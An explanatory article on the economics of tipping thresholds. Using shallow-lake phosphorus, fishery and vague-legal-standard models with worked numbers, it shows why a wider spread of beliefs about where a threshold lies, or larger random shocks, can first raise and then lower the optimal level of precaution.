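# Why greater uncertainty about a tipping threshold can reduce optimal precaution

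## What does it mean to be more uncertain about a tipping threshold?

A tipping threshold is the level of some accumulating quantity at which a system changes abruptly for the worse. Enough phosphorus in a lake turns the water cloudy, and enough carbon dioxide in the air might make an ice sheet collapse. Since the 1970s economists have asked how far a decision-maker should stay from a threshold whose exact location is unknown, which the economist Diekert notes is almost always the case. How the decision-maker should respond to greater uncertainty depends on what "more uncertain" means, and people use the phrase for several quite different changes.

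### A shallow lake and its manager

Shallow lakes are the standard example. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes two conditions, clear and murky, that each tend to sustain themselves. In clear water, underwater plants hold down the sediment, take up nutrients, and shelter tiny algae-eating animals from fish. In murky water, plants get too little light to grow, so waves and feeding fish stir up the mud, the algae-eaters have nowhere to hide, and algae bloom. A clear lake can therefore absorb extra phosphorus for a long time with little visible harm, then suddenly turn murky when the load gets too high.

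Kuiper, van Altena and colleagues (2015) quantify this in *Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes*, using a computer model of an average shallow lake, two metres deep. They ran the model for 20 simulated years at each of many rates of phosphorus inflow, starting once from clear water and once from murky water. The clear lake turned murky at 3.7 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre per day, and the murky lake cleared only when the inflow fell to 1.3. The amount of algae hardly rose before the clear lake turned murky, so a manager who watched only the colour of the water would have had almost no warning. The paper's main finding was that the food web did become less stable beforehand.

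Not all ecologists accept that real lakes behave like this. In *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) compared nutrients and algae in 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. They found that algae rose steadily with nutrients, with no sign of two separate conditions. Over five-year averages, nutrients explained more than 80% of the variation in algae. The argument below therefore uses a model lake, and it applies to a real lake only if that lake has a threshold.

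The manager of the model lake controls the loading, which is the phosphorus that people add each year. The stock is the phosphorus that has built up in the water, say 80 units today. Loading has a benefit because it spares farms and factories the cost of dealing with their waste in some other way. Brozović and Schlenker (2007), in *Resilience, Uncertainty, and the Role of Economics in Ecosystem Management*, weigh this kind of benefit against the harm that the stock does. Each unit of loading also brings the stock nearer to the threshold, which is 100 units in this example. Crossing the threshold is called tipping.

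A threshold is reversible if the manager can end the damage by crossing back, as in Brozović and Schlenker's lake, which returns to its better condition once the stock is low enough. A threshold is irreversible if nothing can undo the crossing, as when a species dies out or salt water spoils an aquifer. Many real cases fall in between, and ecologists call this hysteresis. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, explain that a system with hysteresis usually returns only after the pressure on it has dropped well below the point where it tipped. The gap between 3.7 and 1.3 in the lake simulation is an example.

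In this literature, precaution is how far the manager keeps the stock below the level that would be best without the threshold. Suppose that in a lake with no threshold, the manager would let the phosphorus stock rise to 120 units, where the harm from one more unit equals its benefit. If a threshold at 100 makes the manager stop at 99, precaution is 21 units.

### A wider spread around the same average

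Now suppose the manager no longer knows exactly where the threshold lies. With good data from similar lakes, the manager might believe that it lies between 90 and 110, with every level in that range equally likely. With poor data, the range might be 50 to 150, again with every level equally likely. The average is 100 in both cases. Here, "more uncertainty" means a wider range around the same average.

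Economists call the belief "50 to 150" a mean-preserving spread of the belief "90 to 110". *Uncharted Waters* (2025), a paper on selling new products, gives the exact definition in its appendix, using F(x), the probability that the unknown quantity is at or below x. One belief is a mean-preserving spread of another if the area under its F from the bottom of the range up to x is at least as large as the area under the other's F for every x, and the two areas are equal at the top of the range.

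This area is the average amount by which a stock at x would overshoot the threshold, counting zero whenever the stock falls short. At a stock of 100, the average overshoot is 2.5 units under "90 to 110" and 12.5 units under "50 to 150". At a stock of 150, it is 50 units under both, because no candidate threshold exceeds 150 and both ranges have an average threshold of 100.

Marginal risk is the extra probability of crossing the threshold that one more unit of stock causes. Under "90 to 110", a rise from 95 to 96 adds 5 percentage points because it covers one-twentieth of the range, while a rise from 70 to 71 adds nothing. *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making* (2012), a post on the economics blog Pannell Discussions, gives an example on a scale from 0 to 1. If the manager knows that the threshold is at 0.5, a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 increases the chance of a bad outcome from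 0 to 100%. If the manager instead has a spread of beliefs centred near 0.5, the same rise adds 4 percentage points.

The hazard is the chance of tipping at the next step, given that tipping has not happened yet. It equals the marginal risk divided by the probability of having survived so far, or f(x) / (1 − F(x)), where f is the threshold's probability density and F is its cumulative distribution. Suppose a manager believes the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 90 to 110, and the stock has reached 100 without harm. The marginal risk of the next unit is about 5%, judged from the start, before anyone knows whether the stock will get that far. Half of the candidate levels have now been ruled out, so the hazard is about 5% divided by 50%, or 10%.

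This calculation assumes that it is immediately visible when a lake has tipped. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, instead let the catastrophe occur after a random delay once the stock crosses the threshold, so seeing no change in the lake is weaker evidence that the stock is still below the threshold.

### Other changes that go by the same name

A manager who knows the threshold exactly can still face random shocks, which are chance movements of the stock that better research on the threshold would not prevent. For example, heavy rain can wash fertiliser off the fields and raise a lake's stock from 95 units to 103, although nobody decided to add anything. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* that such noise can push a system into a different state without any change in the underlying conditions.

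Not knowing the threshold is different from facing outside shocks. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2025) models a reserve that is subject to such shocks and tips if it falls to a fixed but unknown level. The decision-maker risks tipping, and learns about the tipping level, only when the reserve reaches a new low. The lake tips when its stock is too high, so a stock of 85 is safe if the lake has previously stayed clear at 90. Brozović and Schlenker also separate shocks from ignorance of the threshold, using one term for the shocks and a probability distribution for the manager's beliefs.

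A shift in the average is also easy to mistake for a wider spread. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) quotes the economists Grant and Quiggin, who argued in 2013 that the case for precaution lies in choices where "most surprises are unpleasant", and builds that idea into a formal rule for choosing under unawareness. For the lake, unpleasant surprises mean that the new possibilities lie mostly on the low side, so "90 to 110" becomes, say, "50 to 110". That range is wider, but its average has also dropped from 100 to 80. A manager who now holds the stock lower has a good reason, but much of that reason is that the threshold is probably nearer.

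Brozović and Schlenker remark that in one strand of the earlier research "an increase in uncertainty" just means an increase in the hazard rate, which raises the overall chance of disaster. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (2015) models climate tipping with a yearly hazard that depends on warming. The probability of tipping within a century is 1 − exp(−H), where H is the sum of the yearly hazards. A steady hazard of 0.5% a year gives about 39%, and 1% a year gives about 63%. Doubling the hazard makes tipping more likely by any given date. By contrast, a mean-preserving spread from "90 to 110" to "50 to 150" raises the chance that the threshold lies below 80 from zero to 30%, but lowers the chance that it lies below 105 from 75% to 55%.

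### More care, or only more regret?

Most people expect that the less we know about a danger, the more careful we should be. *Agreement for the Implementation of the Provisions of the United Nations Convention* (Centre for International Law, 1995), a treaty on fish stocks that cross national boundaries, makes this a rule in Article 6: "States shall be more cautious when information is uncertain, unreliable or inadequate." The article also forbids States to use a lack of scientific information as a reason for delaying conservation measures. For new fisheries, it requires them to set cautious catch limits early and keep them until there are enough data to judge the effect of fishing.

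Article 6 contains two versions of the precautionary principle. The weaker version forbids using ignorance as an excuse but leaves open how much caution is right. Under the stronger version, caution should increase as the information gets worse. Only the stronger version is at issue here.

A manager who wants to run no risk can let the stock rise to just under 90 if the threshold lies somewhere from 90 to 110, but has to stop just under 50 if it lies somewhere from 50 to 150. For such a manager, a wider range around the same midpoint always means keeping the stock lower. Most managers accept some risk, though, because each unit of restraint means giving up some benefit.

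Whether uncertainty makes people worse off is a separate question from whether it gives them a reason to act differently. Kimball (1989), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, made this distinction for people who save against an uncertain income. He used "risk aversion" for how much a person dislikes uncertainty and "prudence" for the tendency to prepare for it. He also warned that the compensation needed to offset a risk's effect on a person's decision is often different from the compensation needed to offset its effect on their welfare.

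A saver can dislike a risk without saving more because of it. Suppose that having w to spend next year is worth 20w − w². A certain 5 is then worth 75, while an even chance of 3 or 7 is worth the average of 51 and 91, which is 71, so the saver is worse off with the gamble. But the decision about how much to save depends on the marginal value of spending next year, which is 20 − 2w. With the certain 5 it is 10, and with the gamble it is the average of 14 and 6, which is also 10, so the gamble doesn't change how much the saver saves.

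Greater variability in an uncertain quantity raises the best level of an action if the gain from doing a little more of it is a convex function of that quantity, meaning that its graph bends upward. If the graph bends downward, greater variability lowers the best level. Neither condition is about whether the person dislikes uncertainty. Kimball traces this general rule to Rothschild and Stiglitz.

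The lake manager is in the same position. Not knowing where the threshold is can never be an advantage, since a manager who knows can do anything that one who doesn't know can do. Whether the manager should also keep the stock lower depends on the benefit of reducing it by one unit.

In *Optimal management of an ecosystem with an unknown threshold*, Brozović and Schlenker (2011) found that as uncertainty about the threshold's location grows, the best level of precaution can first rise and then fall. A manager who knows less about where the threshold is can therefore have reason to keep less distance from it.

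## Why can a wider spread of beliefs lower the best level of caution?

In the simplest model that gives this result, the manager chooses a stock x once, with no chance to observe the lake and adjust. Each unit of stock is worth b. The lake tips if x reaches a threshold T, which the manager does not know. If it tips, the manager loses a fixed amount D, however far x exceeds T. Chance events such as rain do not change the stock.

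Economists of law use the same model for a firm that must choose how much to pollute before knowing where a court will draw the legal limit. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, Calfee and Craswell (1985) write the expected gain of someone facing a fixed fine as the benefit of the activity minus the fine times the probability that the limit is below the chosen level. For the lake manager this becomes bx − D·F(x), where F(x) is the probability that the threshold is at or below x.

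One more unit of stock yields a benefit b. It also raises the chance of tipping by the marginal risk f(x), which adds D·f(x) to the expected loss, where D is the loss if tipping occurs. The manager should therefore stop where b = D·f(x).

Suppose the manager's belief about T follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so about two-thirds of the probability lies within one σ of the mean. Raising σ while holding μ fixed is a mean-preserving spread. In the worked example, μ and D/b are both 100, so the loss from tipping equals the value of 100 units of stock. Adding a unit is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of tipping by less than one percentage point.

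Every unit of stock has the same value, so a manager facing no threshold would raise the stock forever. The example therefore caps the stock at 130. Precaution is 130 minus the chosen stock, and the safety margin is the average threshold, 100, minus the chosen stock. Precaution is always 30 units more than the safety margin, so the two rise and fall together.

### Where the margin peaks

The normal density at x is f(x) = (1/(σ√(2π)))·exp(−(μ − x)²/(2σ²)). Setting this equal to b/D and taking logarithms gives (μ − x)²/(2σ²) = ln(D/(bσ√(2π))), and so the safety margin is

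μ − x = σ·√(2·ln(D/(bσ√(2π)))).

The equation b = D·f(x) also has a solution at the same distance above the mean, but that is a bad place to stop. The marginal risk is falling there, so the expected damage from each unit is greater than its benefit just before that point and smaller just after it.

The formula multiplies σ by the number of standard deviations that the manager keeps between the stock and the average threshold. That number shrinks as σ grows, from about 2.0 at σ = 5 to about 1.2 at σ = 20 and 0.5 at σ = 35. The product therefore rises with σ at first, then falls once the number shrinks proportionally faster than σ grows.

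Let A = D/(b√(2π)), which is 39.9 in the example. The margin is widest where the slope of its square, 2σ²·ln(A/σ), is zero. This happens when ln(A/σ) = 1/2, so σ = A/√e = D/(b√(2πe)), which is 24.2. The square root in the formula for the margin then equals 1, so the widest margin is exactly one standard deviation.

The table gives the best choice at several levels of spread, with b set to 1 and the figures rounded.

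| σ | Best stock | Margin below 100 | Chance of tipping | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89.8 | 10.2 | 2.1% | 87.7 |
| 10 | 83.4 | 16.6 | 4.8% | 78.6 |
| 20 | 76.5 | 23.5 | 12.0% | 64.5 |
| 24.2 | 75.8 | 24.2 | 15.9% | 59.9 |
| 30 | 77.3 | 22.7 | 22.5% | 54.8 |
| 35 | 82.1 | 17.9 | 30.4% | 51.6 |
| 37 | 130 | none | 79.1% | 50.9 |
| 50 | 130 | none | 72.6% | 57.4 |

### Why the margin grows and then shrinks

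Consider a stock of 85. At σ = 5, the manager is nearly sure the threshold is higher, and the next unit adds only 0.09 percentage points to the chance of tipping, so it is worth adding. At σ = 15, the next unit adds 1.6 points because the wider belief puts more probability on thresholds near 85, and the manager should retreat. At σ = 30, it adds 1.2 points, which still justifies staying lower, though by less. At σ = 60, it adds 0.64 points. The manager now thinks the threshold could be almost anywhere, so giving up one unit removes very little danger, and the unit is worth adding again.

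Spreading a belief about the threshold first raises the marginal risk at any stock below the average, then lowers it. A little spread brings risk to levels that used to be safe, which makes it worthwhile to reduce the stock. As the belief spreads further, the same total probability covers a longer range, so there is less of it at each point and each unit of restraint reduces risk by less. For a normal belief, the marginal risk at a stock d units below the average rises until the standard deviation σ equals d, then falls.

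Brozović and Schlenker give the same explanation in words. A manager who is certain of being just below the threshold gains nothing by holding back further. Some uncertainty makes holding back worthwhile. With enough uncertainty, the drop in risk from reductions is negligible and doesn't justify their cost. Economists of law find the same pattern. According to FindLaw's encyclopedia entry on legal error, Calfee and Craswell's analysis found that people tend to take too much care unless the errors in setting the standard vary a great deal.

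In the earlier example from Pannell Discussions, preventing a small rise past the likeliest threshold saves the whole loss if the manager knows where the threshold is. Under the wide belief, it saves only 4% of the loss on average, because the probability is spread more thinly around that point. Similarly, for the lake manager at σ = 20, a rise from 99 to 101 adds about four percentage points to the probability of crossing the threshold. The expected cost is about 4 and the benefit is 2, so the manager should still refuse the rise, but the cost would be 100 if the threshold were known to lie between those levels. At σ = 40 the expected cost of the same rise is slightly less than 2, so the manager should accept it.

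Pannell concluded that recognising realistic uncertainty may lead reasonable people to milder action than a sharp threshold would seem to require. In the comments, a reader named Thomas Brinsmead objected that someone picking berries near a cliff in fog will surely keep well away from where the edge might be. Pannell tried his example with a decision-maker who strongly dislikes risk, and the best intensity of management rose only from 0.75 to 0.8. Brinsmead answered that the shift would be large if the loss from crossing the threshold were at least ten times the benefit of going nearer.

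Both are right, for different values of D/b. The margin peaks at a spread proportional to D/b, and disliking risk works much like a larger D. When D/b is 100, the margin peaks at σ = 24.2. When D/b is 1,000, it peaks at σ = 242, and a manager whose best guess is 100 would rarely be that unsure. The berry picker keeps more distance as the fog thickens, for any amount of fog that is likely to occur, and a catastrophe that destroys everything gives the picker even more reason to do so.

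### The jump to the cap

As σ rises from 24.2 to about 36.9, the margin shrinks smoothly, and the best stock at the end of that range is 85.4. Beyond that point, the best stock jumps to 130, and precaution falls from about 45 units to zero.

The jump happens because the marginal risk is highest at the average threshold and lower on both sides. At σ = 37, each unit between 85.6 and 114.4 adds slightly more than one point to the chance of tipping, so its expected loss slightly exceeds its benefit. These units together lose the manager about 1.5 units of value. Past 114.4, each unit's benefit exceeds its expected loss because the manager has already taken on much of the risk, and the units up to 130 gain back about 1.6. Going to 130 is therefore better than stopping at 85.6, although stopping at 100 would be worse than either. At a slightly smaller spread, the loss over the middle stretch exceeds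 the gain beyond it, so the manager stops before that stretch.

The cap's position determines when this happens. If the cap were at 150, the jump would come at about σ = 30, because there would be more low-risk units to collect on the far side. If the cap were at 100, there would be no jump, and the margin would shrink to zero at σ = 39.9, where even the highest marginal risk has dropped to one point per unit. The peak at 24.2 is the same in all three cases.

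The jump also shows a limitation of the model, which lets the manager choose only once. The manager accepts a 79% chance of tipping because 130 units of stock minus an expected loss of 79 is better than the result of any more careful choice. A manager who could stop at 90, look at the lake and decide again would have more options.

### Knowing less still costs the manager

The expected payoff in the table falls from 87.7 at σ = 5 to 51.6 at σ = 35 and keeps falling right up to the jump, so the manager's adjustments never make up for the lost knowledge.

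In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov consider a feedlot that has to guess how much of its waste a regulator will require it to capture. If the law becomes a little vaguer, the firm gains almost nothing by slightly changing how much it captures, because its old choice was already the best one. The vagueness has a much larger direct effect on its chance of a penalty. Likewise, for a lake manager who keeps the stock below 100, a wider bell curve makes it more likely that the threshold is lower than the stock, and a small adjustment cannot undo this.

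Baker and Raskolnikov also warn that with a fixed penalty the direct effect can be positive or negative, and in the lake example it changes sign at the jump. A manager at 130 is above the average threshold, so a wider spread of beliefs raises the chance that the threshold is above 130. The expected payoff rises from 50.9 at σ = 37 to 57.4 at σ = 50. Learning T before choosing would still be very valuable. The manager could then stop just short of T, or go to the cap when T was above 130 or so low that staying below it would be worse than tipping. With that information, the expected payoff at σ = 50 would be 93.4.

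Research that narrows a manager's belief about the threshold can make the manager more careful. Suppose a survey of the lake cuts σ from 35 to 24.2 and leaves the average at 100. The best stock then drops from 82.1 to 75.8, the chance of tipping drops from 30% to 16%, and the expected payoff rises by about 8. The survey is valuable partly because it leads the manager to hold back. Brinsmead's berry picker benefits in the opposite way, because locating the cliff to within 100 metres instead of a kilometre opens up 900 metres more ground to pick.

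Whether the manager becomes more or less careful also depends on how caution is measured. As σ rises from 5 to 24.2, the manager moves further from the average threshold, but the accepted risk of crossing the threshold rises from 2% to 16%. Beyond σ = 24.2 the distance starts to shrink, while the accepted risk keeps rising until the jump. Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, prefers to measure caution by the accepted risk, since lawyers advise clients on how likely a position is to survive a challenge. He argues that this measure removes much of the well-known ambiguity about vague law, because greater certainty generally leads people to take positions that are more likely to be legal.

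### Does the result come from the bell curve?

Precaution also rises and then falls under the flat beliefs of the earlier example, in which every level in a range is equally likely. Under "90 to 110", each unit in the range adds five points to the chance of tipping, so the manager stops just under 90. Under "60 to 140", each unit adds 1.25 points, which is still more risk than the unit is worth, so the manager stops just under 60. Under "40 to 160", each unit adds only 0.83 points, a risk worth taking, so the manager goes to the cap. Precaution therefore rises from 40 units to 70 and then drops straight to zero, instead of declining gradually as it does with the normal distribution.

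Suppose that x is the best stock under the old belief, so that f(x) = b/D and the marginal risk is rising there. A slightly wider belief makes the manager raise the stock if it lowers the marginal risk at x, and lower the stock if it raises that risk. Changes elsewhere in the distribution matter only if they make the best stock jump. Calfee and Craswell reach the same marginal condition without assuming any shape for the distribution. They add that the best fixed fine is the marginal harm divided by the marginal probability of punishment, whereas the older rule divided the total harm by the total probability.

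A mean-preserving spread restricts only the area under F, so it does not determine the marginal risk at x. Suppose the manager puts 90% weight on the old belief, "90 to 110", and 10% on "0 to 200". The average is still 100 and the spread is much wider. But the marginal risk is more than 4.5 points per unit between 90 and 110 and only 0.05 points below 90, so the manager still stops just under 90. Anyone who claims that uncertainty justifies less caution has to show that it lowers the marginal risk at the level where the manager would otherwise stop.

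If the whole belief stretches evenly around its average, the marginal risk will eventually fall below b/D everywhere, unless the belief puts a lump of probability on a single level. This is because a distribution that is twice as wide is half as high, whatever its shape. Precaution also has a limit that holds for every belief. The manager can always go to 130 and tip for certain, which leaves 130 − 100 = 30, so no belief can justify a stock below 30, however much the uncertainty grows.

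Similar results appear outside the one-shot model. Raskolnikov's simulations gave the same relation between certainty and accepted risk when he replaced the normal distribution with several other plausible ones, though he notes that simulations are not a proof. *Uncertain climate thresholds and optimal economic growth* (Keller, Bolker and Bradford, 2004) uses a model of the whole economy with a possible collapse of the ocean's overturning circulation. It finds that uncertainty about the damage and about the carbon dioxide level that triggers the collapse can reduce the best near-term cuts in emissions, though significant cuts may still be justified to avoid or delay even small damages.

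Hoeppner and Lyhs (2016), in *Behavior Under Vague Standards*, tested this pattern by having people choose a level of activity under an uncertain limit. Baker and Raskolnikov report that the subjects set a slider beside a display of the payoffs at each position. Subjects chose less activity than was efficient only when the limit varied little, and chose more than was efficient as it became more variable. This supports the rise and fall of caution as a description of behaviour. However, even minimal variability made individual choices erratic, so the experiment is weak evidence that subjects were working out marginal risks.

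Thinning the risk at a point lowers the best level of caution only when the damage comes all at once. Baker and Raskolnikov also consider fines that grow in proportion to how far the firm falls short. In the lake version, the manager loses k for every unit by which the stock overshoots the threshold. One more unit of stock then adds k·F(x) to the expected loss, because it deepens the overshoot whenever the threshold has already been passed. The manager stops where F(x) = b/k. If k is ten times b, the manager accepts a 10% chance of overshooting, which under a normal belief always puts the stock 1.28 standard deviations below the average threshold. That margin is 12.8 units at σ = 10 and 51.3 units at σ = 40, and it keeps growing as σ rises.

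## What do random shocks do to caution when the threshold is known?

In the one-shot model, only the threshold's location was uncertain. In the reverse case, the manager knows exactly where the threshold is but faces random shocks to the stock, such as heavy rain. Brozović and Schlenker solve this case first, then make the threshold uncertain.

### A lake that the manager adjusts every year

The manager chooses a loading every year, without end. If this year's stock is X and the threshold is X_c, next year's stock is

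BX + b + l + v, plus an extra r if that sum reaches X_c.

Here B is the share of the stock that carries over from one year to the next, b is the natural inflow, and l is the loading. The shock v is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σv. The extra input r is phosphorus that the lake recycles when it is murky. The threshold is reversible because r disappears in any year when the sum stays below X_c. Each year's payoff is kl − X², so each unit of loading adds k and the harm grows with the square of the stock. The manager discounts next year's payoff by a factor δ.

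The total loading, c = BX + b + l, is everything that the manager can foresee before the shock arrives. Because l = c − BX − b, the year's payoff is kc − k(BX + b) − X². Today's stock appears only in terms that the manager can no longer change, and the future depends on c alone. The best total loading is therefore the same whatever today's stock is (Proposition 1). For example, if the best total is 0.50, B is 0.1 and b is 0.02, a manager with a stock of 0.5 adds 0.43. If an unlucky year leaves the stock at 1.5, the manager adds 0.33 to keep the total at 0.50.

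The shock v also makes an exact solution possible. With it, a tiny increase in total loading makes crossing the threshold only slightly more likely, so the usual method of setting a derivative to zero works. Without it, a tiny increase at the threshold would add all of r at once, and the sudden drop in the payoff would make that method fail. Any σv above zero is enough. Earlier studies of similar lakes had to approximate the best policy by computer.

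By Proposition 2, the value of all future years is a smooth function of the stock, and one more unit of stock lowers it by 2X + Bk. The 2X is this year's extra harm. The Bk arises because B of that unit will remain next year, and the manager will have to give up that much loading, worth k per unit, to stay on plan.

### The best total loading, term by term

Proposition 3 gives the best total loading c̄. Writing z for (X_c − c̄)/σv, the number of standard deviations between the planned total and the threshold, it is

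c̄ = (k/2)(1/δ − B) − r·[1 − Φ(z)] − (1/2)·(φ(z)/σv)·(Bkr + 2X_c·r + r²),

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. Since c̄ also appears inside z, a computer has to find it by trial.

The first term is the target stock, the level the manager would aim for if it were certain which side of the threshold the lake would be on. One more unit of loading adds a benefit of k now, but next year it adds 2X in harm and loses Bk in benefit from forgone loading. Setting k = δ(2X + Bk) gives X = (k/2)(1/δ − B).

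The second term, r times the probability of crossing, offsets the phosphorus that the lake itself will add on average, so it lowers the loading but not the expected stock.

The third term is precaution, the gap between the target and the expected stock. The fraction φ(z)/σv is the marginal risk per unit of total loading, and the bracket after it is the loss from crossing. At the threshold, the extra r raises the harm from X_c² to (X_c + r)², a difference of 2X_c·r + r², and the part of r that carries over adds a loss of Bkr in forgone loading. Precaution is therefore half the marginal risk times the loss from crossing. In the one-shot model, the manager stopped where the marginal risk times the loss equalled the benefit of a unit. The same product appears here, but the risk comes from a shock instead of a vague belief. By Proposition 4, precaution is never negative if the threshold is above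 zero.

Shocks that arrive after the lake's condition for the year is settled have no such effect. In Brozović and Schlenker's model, these shocks drop out of the formula, however large they are, if they are equally variable in the clear and the murky lake. They cannot push the lake over the threshold, and the manager can offset them the next year. If they are more variable in the murky lake, the difference in variance adds to the loss from crossing, and the manager becomes more careful.

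### Precaution in one lake as the shocks grow

Brozović and Schlenker take their numbers from an earlier lake study by Peterson and co-authors: k = 1.5, δ = 0.99, B = 0.1 and r = 0.2. The target stock is then 0.75 × (1.0101 − 0.1), or about 0.683. Suppose the threshold is at 0.8, a little above the target. Crossing costs 0.03 + 0.32 + 0.04 = 0.39, about as much as losing 0.26 units of loading. Solving the formula for several sizes of shock gives these results:

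| Shock size σv | Best total loading | Chance of crossing | Marginal risk per 0.01 of loading | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.657 | 0.2% | 0.13 points | 0.026 |
| 0.1 | 0.591 | 1.8% | 0.45 points | 0.088 |
| 0.2 | 0.520 | 8.1% | 0.75 points | 0.146 |
| 0.3 | 0.496 | 15.6% | 0.80 points | 0.155 |
| 0.4 | 0.493 | 22.2% | 0.74 points | 0.145 |
| 0.8 | 0.519 | 36.3% | 0.47 points | 0.091 |

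Precaution peaks at about 0.156, when σv is about 0.28. At that point the manager holds the expected stock more than a fifth below the target, although the target is on the safe side of the threshold.

With shocks of 0.05, a manager who ignored the threshold would cross it in less than 1% of years, so there is little risk to remove. With shocks of 0.3, the same manager would cross it in 35% of years, and cutting the total loading by 0.19 would lower this by 19 percentage points, to about 16%. With shocks of 0.8, the manager would cross it in 44% of years, and a cut of 0.16 would lower this by only 8 points. At that level, the weather mostly determines whether the lake crosses the threshold, while cutting the loading requires no less sacrifice than before.

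Proposition 5 covers the case where the shocks grow without bound. The chance of crossing then approaches one half whatever the manager does. Precaution goes to zero and the expected stock returns to the target, while the total loading approaches 0.583, which is r/2 below the target.

By Proposition 6, for any size of shock and any values of the other parameters, there is some threshold level at which a slightly larger shock lowers the best total loading, which means more caution. By Proposition 7, for any given threshold, once the shocks are large enough, making them larger raises the best total loading, which means less caution.

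With the same parameters, precaution also has a single peak at other thresholds, though these propositions do not prove that it does in every lake. With a threshold at 0.5, below the target, precaution peaks at about 0.27 when σv is about 0.1. With a threshold at 1.2, it peaks at about 0.10 when σv is about 0.6. The further the threshold is above the target, the larger the shocks can be before increasing them further justifies less care. If the threshold is far below the target and the shocks are small, the formula can have several solutions. The manager then has to compare staying clear of the threshold with accepting a murky lake, much like the choice that causes the jump in the one-shot model.

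Tsur and Zemel had earlier reached a different conclusion. They modelled a reversible catastrophe as a penalty incurred when it strikes, and found that greater risk always calls for more care. Brozović and Schlenker say the difference comes from how shocks work in their lake model. A large shock can push the stock over the threshold, but an equally large shock in the other direction can bring a murky lake back, so more variability can help as well as harm. They also note that two earlier computer studies of lakes show the same rise and fall, which one did not mention and the other attributed to its numerical method.

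### What the result depends on

The manager can choose any loading, including a negative one, which would mean removing phosphorus from the lake. This assumption lets the manager undo any shock within a year, which is why the best total loading does not depend on today's stock.

With these parameters the assumption matters little. Only a tenth of the stock carries over, so at σv = 0.3 the manager would need to remove phosphorus only if the stock went above about 4.8, six times the threshold. But in a lake that kept 90% of its phosphorus, holding the stock at 0.68 would allow a yearly loading of only about 0.05, while a single shock of 0.5 would leave 0.45 to offset the following year. The manager could stop all loading and still be far off plan for years. Harmful shocks would then accumulate, giving the manager a reason to keep a safety margin that the formula leaves out.

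The payoff is also linear in loading, so the manager loses nothing by adding a lot in one year and little in the next, though farms and factories probably would. *On the optimally controlled stochastic shallow lake* (2023) uses a benefit equal to the logarithm of loading, so each further cut lowers the benefit by more and a loading of zero is ruled out. Its lake follows a smooth curve instead of having a sharp threshold, and for some parameters it has two resting points, one low in phosphorus and one high. Without shocks, there can be a starting phosphorus stock from which two different plans are equally good, so the best plan does depend on the stock. With shocks, the lake moves between the two resting points.

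In Brozović and Schlenker's lake model, the only lasting effect of crossing the threshold is the small part of r that carries over. They expect that a manager who could not easily cross back would have an even stronger reason to avoid crossing.

The harm term X² is also a problem when the shocks are large. The stock X can be negative in this model, which makes sense if X is a logarithm or is measured from a baseline, but X² then counts an unusually clean lake as harmed. The stock is negative in about 5% of years at σv = 0.3 and about 26% at σv = 0.8. The exact figures in the last row of the table are therefore doubtful as a description of a lake, but the fall in marginal risk behind them is not in doubt, because a wide bell curve is low everywhere.

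### Three kinds of uncertainty in a fishery

Fisheries economists have studied random shocks for longer, and they have compared them with errors in measuring the stock. In a fishery, the danger is that the stock falls too low. The manager chooses the escapement, the number of fish left in the sea after the harvest, so more caution means a larger escapement.

Reed (1979), in *Optimal escapement levels in stochastic and deterministic harvesting models*, modeled a fish stock whose growth is multiplied by a random factor each year. The manager knows the size of the stock before setting the harvest, and each fish is worth the same no matter how many are caught. Reed proved that the best policy is to leave the same number of fish every year, and that under fairly general conditions this number is the same as it would be without randomness.

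Suppose fish follow a standard growth curve in which the sea can hold 100 units and s units left after harvest become s + s(1 − s/100) next year. With a discount rate of 5%, the best escapement is 47.5, the point where leaving one more fish adds 1.05 fish next year. The stock then grows to 72.4, and the harvest is 24.9. If random shocks raise or lower next year's stock by up to 30%, it ends up between 50.7 and 94.2, and the harvest between 3.2 and 46.7. The average harvest is still 24.9, and since only the average counts, the manager has no reason to change the escapement. This result is exact only if the stock recovers to at least 47.5 even in the worst year. With shocks of up to 50%, the stock can fall short of that level, and the result is only approximate.

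Reed's constant escapement corresponds to the constant total loading in the lake. In both models the payoff is linear in the manager's choice, and the manager observes the stock and corrects it every year. But Reed's growth curve has no threshold in the range where the manager keeps the stock, so there is no marginal risk of crossing one for the shocks to change. *Harvesting a Renewable Resource under Uncertainty* (Saphores, 2002) adds the risk of extinction, a threshold with a known location. In that model, the best stock at which to harvest and the best amount to take no longer move in one direction as growth becomes more random.

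Whether risk aversion makes a manager more cautious depends on which option is riskier. Kelsall, Quaas and Quérou (2023), in *Risk aversion in renewable resource harvesting*, consider a manager who is averse to risk but does not mind uneven income from year to year. Constant escapement is still the best policy, but under common assumptions about risk aversion, the manager leaves fewer fish as the risk grows. Fish in the sea are a risky investment and money in the bank is a safe one, so the manager shifts wealth from fish to the bank. This effect is large in their application to cod in the eastern Baltic. In the lake, adding phosphorus is the risky option, so a manager who dislikes risk adds less.

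### Not knowing the size of the stock

Reed assumed that the manager knows how many fish there are. Clark and Kirkwood (1986), in *On uncertain renewable resource stocks*, dropped this assumption because managers often know the size of a fish stock only to within 50% either way. In their model, the manager knows how many fish escaped last year but not how many there are now. For some expected stock sizes, the best policy was less cautious than Reed's, and in rare cases it was best to fish the stock to extinction.

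Sethi, Costello and colleagues (2004), in *Fishery Management Under Multiple Uncertainty*, combined errors in growth, in measurement and in carrying out the quota. Large errors in growth or in the quota barely changed the best policy, but large measurement errors changed it a great deal, raising the best harvest at low and middling readings and lowering it at very high ones. With readings that could be wrong by 50% either way, the manager should close the fishery only when the reading is below about 30, instead of the 47.5 that applies with perfect readings. Above 30, the manager should take about seven of every ten further fish. At a reading of 60, the harvest is about 21 fish, compared with 12.5 under perfect readings. At readings above 100, the harvest is smaller than it would be with perfect readings, because such high readings are probably overestimates.

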